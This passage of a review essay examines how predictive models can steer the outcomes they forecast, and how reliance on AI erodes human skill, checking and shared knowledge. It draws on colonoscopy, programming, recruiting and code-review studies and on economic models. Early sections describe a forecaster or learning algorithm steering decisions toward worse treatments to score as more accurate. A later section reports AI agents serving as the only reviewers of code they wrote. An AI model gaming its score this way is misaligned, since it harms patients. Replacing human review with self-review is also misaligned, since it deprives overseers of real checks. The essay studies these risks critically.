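Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for the patient's survival, with a small bonus for accuracy. If survival rates under the two treatments differ by more than 20 percentage points, she cannot gain by steering the doctor to the worse one for a bonus of at most 0.2. The other is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the forecaster's error, so that she gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. In the drug example, the honest forecast of 60% would then have the lowest error. But at the bank, this second method would give full marks to honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% alike because, unlike the first, it does not take account of whether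 the outcome is good.

### Who would do the steering?

A hospital that refits its model every year takes the latest outcomes as given and looks for the model that best matches them, so it is not steering in this sense. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining of this kind leads to an honest forecast, and that the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, a newspaper that began with a forecast of 50% would drift to 10%, and one that began with 70% would drift to 90%, without either choosing its forecast for the score. Although retraining does not search for a harmful model, it can still settle on one, as at the cancer centre.

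Steering requires a process that compares models by their accuracy after people have acted on their predictions. Trial and error is one such process. In simulations by Tsoy and colleagues, a learning algorithm that had no information about how strongly outcomes responded to its forecasts tried various forecasts and soon settled close to the distorted ones that their formulas predict. An institution can also steer outcomes without meaning to. If a hospital group tries several models on its wards and keeps whichever has the highest AUC in live use, it will favour models that make outcomes more predictable, even if every developer was only trying to fit the data.

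How much anyone can gain by steering depends on how much influence the predictions have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this as performative power, which is the largest average change in people's outcomes or behaviour that a firm could cause by altering its algorithm:

P = maximum over the firm's possible actions of the average distance between each person's data with and without that action

Under certain conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times P, the system's performative power. A system in a silent trial has no performative power, so it can become more accurate only by learning. Authority makes steering possible. In a simple market model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none because people can switch. A transplant score resembles the monopoly in that patients on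 the waiting list cannot switch to a different score.

### Evidence from outside the models

The results on steering and scoring rules are proofs about simplified worlds, supported by simulations. There is older evidence from other fields that real predictions can bring about their own outcomes. King and Mertens describe a 1960s experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable progress. The researchers had actually picked about 20% of the children at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. Later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects. But because the pupils were chosen at random, any accuracy the predictions had beyond chance came from how teachers responded.

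Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites their research but makes a weaker claim about machine learning, that systems in use at least change behaviour.

There is also direct evidence that digital platforms can steer people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down the page reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. They combine this result with assumptions about how a shopping site gets its visitors, and estimate that a dominant search engine could influence about 30% of a competitor's traffic. This evidence does not show that any platform steers people to make its predictions more accurate.

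None of these works documents a hospital model that harmed patients while its AUC held steady or rose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only simulated data, and King and Mertens's police captains are imaginary. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance because the usual accuracy checks would not reveal such harm. A trial that gave only some doctors access to the model could reveal it, but Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, note that repeating such trials after every model update is often infeasible.

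The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which van Amsterdam and colleagues mention, is meant for the same kind of decision as the one at the cancer centre. It is intended to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. They do not report that its use has harmed anyone. If the treatment is futile for those patients, withholding it should change neither their survival nor the score's AUC. If a hospital used to treat everyone and its mix of patients has not changed, a rise in the AUC after it adopts the score would be a reason to suspect that the treatment had been working.

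## Do people lose the skill to check the system?

A hospital whose records can hide a score's mistakes needs doctors who can judge cases without the score. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) uses the operators of industrial plants to explain why automation might leave an institution without such people. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates every task he can and leaves the operator with the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate. Usually she has to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. She then needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched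 for years may control the process like an inexperienced one in an emergency.

Automation can also make difficult cases harder by removing the easy ones people practice on. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans a year, 50 of them difficult. If software takes over the other 950, she still reads every difficult scan but gets a twentieth of her former practice.

Deskilling is only one reason people may perform badly without a system. A novice who has always had the system may never acquire the skill, which *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) calls never-skilling. Or someone may still have the skill but try less hard.

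*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is the easiest failure to detect, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. A novice who never learned the skill has no such record. Someone who is only making less effort should perform well again as soon as they have a reason to concentrate, whereas someone who has lost the skill has to relearn it. Most studies measure only performance, so they cannot easily distinguish between lost skill, skill never learned, and reduced effort.

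### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. It has little authority, since the doctor decides what to do about each mark.

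Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It switched on and off automatically by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

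Before the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men (45% compared with 38%). Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would make them less common in the later group, while the sex difference would make them more common. The groups could also differ in other ways, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

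Workload is another possible cause, since busier doctors may have hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study does not report withdrawal time (how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out), which would have shown whether doctors hurried.

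Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The study's figures support him, since the doctors kept practising without the software, doing 648 such examinations, only 18% fewer than before. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. If the Polish doctors kept that habit on days without the software, they would have found fewer adenomas even though they could still search as well as before.

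The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth, which is about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that this drop was not statistically significant, which counts against real skill loss. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the drop missed significance only because some patients have many adenomas and most have none, which makes the average imprecise. The results for the most dangerous growths are more reassuring. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and the doctors found cancer in 8 of the 648 later patients, compared with 6 of the 795 earlier ones. But with so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real decline.

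In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret this more favourably. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

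Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, in their reply, describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle them. They also raise the possibility that some trials used to validate the software overstate its benefit. Many trials compare doctors using the software with doctors working without it. If the second group have grown used to the software, they may perform worse than they did before it existed. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they ever use the software, in 28% with it, and in 22% without it once they are used to it. A trial comparing the last two rates would show a six-point benefit from the software, although patients would be no better off than before. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the comparison group in each trial had used such software.

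### Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After matching patients with similar characteristics, the researchers analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of which used the software, performed by 53 doctors. They kept a running tally of detections to see whether performance was rising or falling.

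In the rooms without software, detection kept improving among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study. It did not change significantly among doctors who had started below that rate. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, criticize the Japanese study because three years is long enough for a skill to fade but also for doctors to improve for other reasons. Suppose a doctor's detection rate would have risen by five percentage points over three years without the software, but rose by only two with it. The study would show an improvement, even though the software had reduced her gain by three points. To detect that loss, researchers would need a similar group of doctors who never used the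 software.

Henry and East (2026) question the study on different grounds in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors working without the software found 31 invasive cancers, while those using it found 16. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged 21 millimetres across, so doctors were unlikely to need help seeing them. He thinks it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the data did not capture. Okumura thereby concedes that the matching was imperfect. This matters less for the finding on skill, which rests on the trend in the rooms without software rather than on a comparison between rooms.

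Pedersen and colleagues ran their own trial with 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics, covering 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using detection software, 100 with it, and 100 after it was removed. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of five millimetres or more, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it doesn't need to be confirmed by a laboratory test.

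| Study | Doctors | When they worked without the software | Detection without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 19 experienced | On some dates, soon after its arrival | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan | 53, excluding novices | In half of the rooms, over three years | Rose for strong detectors, steady for weak ones |
| Norway | 6 experienced | After its removal | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Norway | 7 inexperienced | After its removal | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

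Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error just excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

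Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Japanese doctors were also still using it in other rooms, and their performance did not decline, so timing cannot be the whole explanation. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software. They found polyps in 26.7% of patients while using it, slightly fewer than before.

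Okumura's reply cites two other retrospective studies from 2025. According to the title of the study by Orzeszko and colleagues, detection software in initial training "improves the quality measures of trainees' future colonoscopies". In the other, Takasu and colleagues examined the benefits and drawbacks of introducing AI in colonoscopy. Okumura concludes that this research, including the Polish study, varies too much in period, population and method to give a firm answer.

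### Experiments on learning

None of these colonoscopy studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software. Researchers have run such experiments with programmers and students, but over much shorter periods.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe an experiment they conducted for the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. According to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks.

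The gap between programmers with and without the AI assistant was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. They tested debugging because people need it to notice when AI-written code is wrong.

The result is about never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, rather than losing one. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of coding experience, but none of them already knew Trio. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted or closed with further work.

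Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill that most adults already have. They gave 354 people 12 fraction problems and gave some of these people an AI assistant that supplied correct answers on request. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the comparison group. The AI group skipped 20% of the problems and the comparison group 11%. Participants could skip without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

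Much of that gap may come from whom the researchers counted. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by asking the AI for answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of 163 people from the comparison group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If the excluded people had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

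Liu and colleagues recognised the flaw and ran a second experiment with 667 people, in which they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. This leaves stronger evidence for worse performance than for giving up.

Both fraction experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The experiments show how people behave just after losing an assistant, when they have had less practice on the problems and have little reason to try hard. That doesn't establish that anyone forgot how to work with fractions, let alone that an expert lost a skill built up over years.

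Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI for this task scored higher than those who couldn't when tested without it, the same day and again a week later.

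| Test taken without AI | After using AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on a new programming library | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| New study topic, same day | 64% | 56% |
| New study topic, a week later | 54% | 50% |

The instructions may explain part of the difference. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to how well they did. Most students who used AI did the work with its help, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. Only 9% mainly had it do the work for them, and their essays a week later were no better than those of students who had not used AI.

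The programmers also did better when they used the assistant to understand the code. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, whereas four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. In the second fraction experiment, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. But these people chose how to use the AI, a point that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) stresses about several such studies. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the fraction problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

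*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of how much people use AI, because it randomly varied the cost of AI help in an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more help when it was cheap. Scores rose between the rounds before and after the AI was available, by 1.95 points among people without it, 1.66 among those for whom it was expensive, and 1.32 among those for whom it was cheap. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak, because a difference as large as the one between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups could arise by chance nearly one time in ten.

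Two more experiments from the second half of 2026 had different results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that adults who had used an assistant to diagnose a problem did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and the less educated among them did modestly better. Contractor and Reyes also cite research finding that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Seniors may already know enough to learn from a good draft, which would make AI more useful to experts than to the novices meant to replace them.

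### Months and years of use

Schools provide some evidence over longer periods. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes an experiment in which unrestricted access to an AI tutor raised nearly 1,000 high-school students' marks on practice problems by 48%. Without the tutor, students who had used it did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor that guided students instead of simply answering them avoided most of the harm. It also cites research by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. These students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences between users and non-users may have contributed. They were also still learning, so a lower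 score could mean that they never acquired a skill, not that they lost one.

The closest match to Bainbridge's concern is a 2018 study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team, which Lenharo reports on. The accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks like deskilling, since people who are merely trying less hard still know what to do. The system had also displaced much more practice than the Polish software did, because it carried out the tasks itself, whereas a doctor with detection software still steers the camera and examines the bowel. One group of accountants cannot show how common such forgetting is, but it suggests that the risk depends on how much of the work the system takes over and for how long.

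In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's 2016 study, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' ability to fly by hand. Bainbridge expected this kind of skill to fade. But flying by hand after the autopilot disconnects is a different skill from noticing an autopilot's mistake while it is still in control.

### Catching the system's mistakes

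Almost all of these studies tested whether people could do a task without the system. Checking the system is a different task, because the person sees its answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come close to testing this, but they measured whether programmers could find errors in quiz code, not whether they would notice a mistake in an assistant's answer during their work.

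*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several studies that directly tested how doctors respond to a system's mistakes. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
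|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. That difference is indirect evidence that losing expertise would make a system's mistakes harder to catch. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

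Skill alone was not enough, since even the very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Sánchez describes another study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader caught 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The readers still had the skill to find such cancers, since they found most of them without the AI, but they used that skill less when the AI had flagged nothing.

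Training does not reliably prevent this. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given faulty advice in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The problem is also not limited to AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

There is even less evidence on whether people get worse at checking a system the longer they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were accurate. Over several weeks, they became less accurate on new claims tested straight after they had used AI. The study had no group that never used AI, so the decline could have other causes, such as boredom or harder claims. None of these studies tests whether experts who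 have relied on a system for years catch fewer of its mistakes than similar experts who have not.

The Polish result is stronger evidence about doctors' ability to catch some kinds of software mistakes than others. If detection software marks a harmless fold of tissue, a doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it, which takes only part of her skill. But when the software misses an adenoma, it leaves no mark to check, so she has to search the bowel as thoroughly as she would without it. Unaided detection is therefore a reasonable measure of her ability to catch missed adenomas.

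The loss of skill would also be hard to notice while the software was working. Suppose the software marks 80 of every 100 adenomas and a doctor working alone would find 70. If she searches just as carefully with the software on and is equally good at finding the adenomas it misses, she will find 14 of the remaining 20, for a total of 94. If her skill then falls by a fifth, as the detection rate did in Poland, she will find 11 of the 20, and the total will drop only to 91. When the software fails, she will find 56 of every 100 adenomas instead of 70.

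## Do people stop producing the knowledge the system replaces?

A doctor who can still catch a system's mistakes may decide that looking for them is no longer worth her time. Suppose an error by the system costs a hospital 50 times as much as checking a case, and a check catches 80% of errors. On average, checking then saves more than it costs only if the system is wrong in more than 2.5% of cases.

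| System's error rate | Does checking pay? | Errors that get through | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 1% | 3 |
| 2.6% | Yes | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 2.4% | No | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| 2% | No | 2% | 2 |
| 1% | No | 1% | 1 |

When the system's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the hospital is better off if it stops checking, because the staff time saved outweighs the harm from the errors that checking would have caught. Its total cost falls from 3 to 2 per case, but the rate of errors that reach patients doubles from 1% to 2%.

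This calculation leaves out what the hospital learned from the checks. At a 5% error rate, doctors who check 1,000 cases find about 40 errors and learn from them how often the system is wrong and with which patients. Once they stop checking, they find none. If the error rate later rises back to 5%, the hospital will still believe it is 2%, and the cost will be 5 per case when checking would bring it down to 3.

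The person who checks also rarely bears the full loss from an error. If the doctor herself loses only 30 from an error, checking is worthwhile for her only when the error rate is above 8.3%. At an error rate of 5%, she would stop checking even though the hospital would want her to continue.

It is hard to distinguish automation bias from a reasonable choice not to check the AI's advice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites evidence that workers rely more on AI advice when a task is hard, even if the AI is less accurate on hard tasks. This may be bias, or it may be because hard cases are also harder to check. If checking a hard case costs $10 and catches 40% of errors, and a missed error costs $100, checking saves money only when the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

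### Handing over the task

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. In their example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12. The employer gives her effort 0.3 times the weight she gives it.

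A worker may be so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking its work is never worthwhile. If doing a task herself takes 1.3 units of effort, she does every task herself. If it takes 1.5, she hands every task to the AI and checks none of them. Her success rate then drops from 75% to 65%, and her value to the employer from 7.1 to 4.9. She knows how accurate the AI is and acts in her own interest, so the result doesn't depend on bias.

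A colleague with the same costs who is good at checking also hands every task to the AI, but finds about 60% of its errors. She succeeds 81% of the time and is worth 8.7 to the employer. The same AI therefore makes her more valuable and the other worker less valuable. If her checking skill faded, checking would be less worthwhile, so she would do less of it and get less practice. Huang and colleagues' main model covers one task at a time, so it does not include this feedback loop.

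### Effort under an AI's authority

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a worker's effort depends on who has the final say. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. An AI finds the organisation's best option in a fraction E of cases, at no cost. The worker finds the option he likes best with probability e, which takes effort. Whichever of them has authority chooses the option it has found, and accepts the other's if it has found none. The worker's effort then satisfies

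g′(e) = (1 − βE)b if the worker has authority

g′(e) = (1 − E)b if the AI has authority

Here g′(e) is the added burden of slightly more effort, b is what his favourite option is worth to him, and β is the fraction of that value he gets from the AI's choice. Since β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he has authority. When the AI has authority, his findings matter only if the AI has found nothing. Under either arrangement, he makes less effort as the AI improves.

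Suppose the organisation gets 90% of its best possible value from the worker's favourite option, and the worker gets half of his best possible value from the AI's choice. Suppose also that b is 1 and that effort e reduces his payoff by e²/2.

| AI finds the best option | Who has authority | Worker finds his favourite | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Worker | 100% | 0.90 |
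| 80% of the time | Worker | 60% | 0.86 |
| 80% of the time | AI | 20% | 0.84 |
| 95% of the time | Worker | 53% | 0.92 |
| 95% of the time | AI | 5% | 0.95 |

An AI that succeeds 80% of the time makes this organisation worse off, because the worker relies on it too much. At 95%, the organisation is best off giving the AI authority, even though the worker then almost stops looking. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. It may even want an "antagonistic" one, whose choices the worker dislikes so much that he makes an effort to avoid them.

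This basic model's assumptions favor AI authority more than a hospital's should. The model assumes that the AI either finds the best option or offers nothing, so nobody has to catch hidden mistakes. It also assumes that the worker's skill does not fade, so his effort recovers as soon as he regains authority.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications were based on data from people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and paid them a bonus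 of up to $20 for accurate screening. The results cover each recruiter's last 32 applications, which followed a practice period.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent more time than those with the 85% AI, but it is doubtful whether they also made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on a second measure, which also accounted for their confidence, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

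Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted its advice. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that the difference in decisions would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

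Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI. The notable difference is that recruiters spent extra time when they knew their AI was weaker, although the experiment's title suggests that good AI made them less attentive. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI should have accepted all of its advice, but they overrode it often enough to be wrong 15% of the time. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it suggests that people adjust their checking less precisely than they do in the models. The recruiters worked for about an hour, so the experiment cannot show how people behave after a system has been right for years.

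### Reviewing code written by AI

Software teams provide evidence from ordinary work. Colleagues can usually review a programmer's change before it becomes part of the program, and AI has increased the amount of code to review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta more than doubled in length over a year, while the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was submitting about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

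*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. AI-assisted changes were a greater burden on reviewers, partly because the developers who submitted them did not take enough responsibility for them. In the hospital example, this corresponds to a higher cost per check. If a check costs 4 instead of 2, it is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%.

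Many changes made with AI get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects. Of these, 12,975 had a recorded review, and in 7,625 of those the only reviewers were AI agents. Humans therefore left a recorded review on about 16% of the pull requests, although they may have read others without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that about 80% of AI-co-authored changes from people who did not already own code in a project were merged without explicit review. When such contributors worked without AI, they received more feedback than anyone else.

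Other evidence suggests that reviewers scrutinize AI-generated code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones but were accepted faster. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that researchers using the same dataset have reached opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

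These findings are compatible if reviewers examine some AI-written changes closely and let many others through. That could be a sensible use of limited time, as in the hospital example, but these results do not show how many errors got through. AI review does not clearly solve the problem either, since Murphy-Hill found that people who used it had no less difficulty keeping up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In that survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. An agent reviewing its own code may repeat its mistakes. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

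Code review also spreads knowledge. In *Agentic Code Review*, the programmer Addy Osmani (2026) recalls that teams learned how their software fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. A reviewer deciding whether to read a change weighs the bugs she might catch against the time it would take. She has little reason to count what her colleagues would later learn from her.

### How shared knowledge can collapse

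Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when a whole community stops producing knowledge that it used to produce as a side effect. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case has no value without the general knowledge.

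1. People make an effort to learn because it helps them with their own cases.
2. The same effort adds a little to general knowledge, which the community shares. Each person's contribution is too small to affect her own decisions, so it gives her no reason to make an effort.
3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so each generation has to renew it.
4. An AI gives people accurate advice about their own cases. They make less effort, and the community renews less of its general knowledge.
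5. With less general knowledge, learning about a case is worth less, so people make even less effort.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. X is the precision of general knowledge. A person's precision about her own case is the sum of what she knows at the start, what she learns through her effort e, and what the AI tells her. A decision succeeds fully if her general estimate and her estimate of the case are each within one unit of the truth. In suitable units, general knowledge in the next generation is

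next X = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + Ie))

where I is the number of people who pool their knowledge and Σ² is how much the world changes in a generation.

Suppose, for example, that I = 100, Σ² = 0.1, effort e lowers a person's utility by e²/2, and people start with a precision of 1 about their own cases. Suppose also that a decision has no value unless both estimates are right. The community eventually settles at these levels.

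| Precision of AI advice | Effort compared with no AI | General estimate right | Case estimate right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 99% | 73% | 72% |
| 2 | 24% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| 5 | 4% | 87% | 99% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% | Over 99% | 52% |

Moderately accurate advice greatly improves decisions, because people lose little general knowledge and learn much more about their own cases. Very accurate advice leaves them worse off than they were without AI. Each person in the last row still does best to rely on the AI, whatever the others do. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know at the start, better advice lowers long-run welfare beyond some finite level of accuracy.

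### When general knowledge vanishes

In this example, general knowledge shrinks but never disappears. It can disappear at a finite level of accuracy only if people's effort is very sensitive to its reward. The elasticity of effort, ε, is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. General knowledge disappears only if ε is above 4, and in this example ε is 1.

The figure of 4 comes from comparing loss with effort when general knowledge, X, is nearly gone. Change in the world destroys about Σ²X² of it per generation, while effort is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is 6, halving X cuts the loss to a quarter but cuts effort to an eighth, so people no longer replace what is lost. General knowledge recovers if ε is 2, because halving X still cuts the loss to a quarter but only halves effort.

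When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge vanishes once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, however much the community had at the start. Below that threshold, a community keeps a large stock of general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. A more accurate AI raises the amount needed. Because the large stock cannot shrink smoothly to nothing, a small improvement in the AI that crosses the threshold can cause a sudden collapse.

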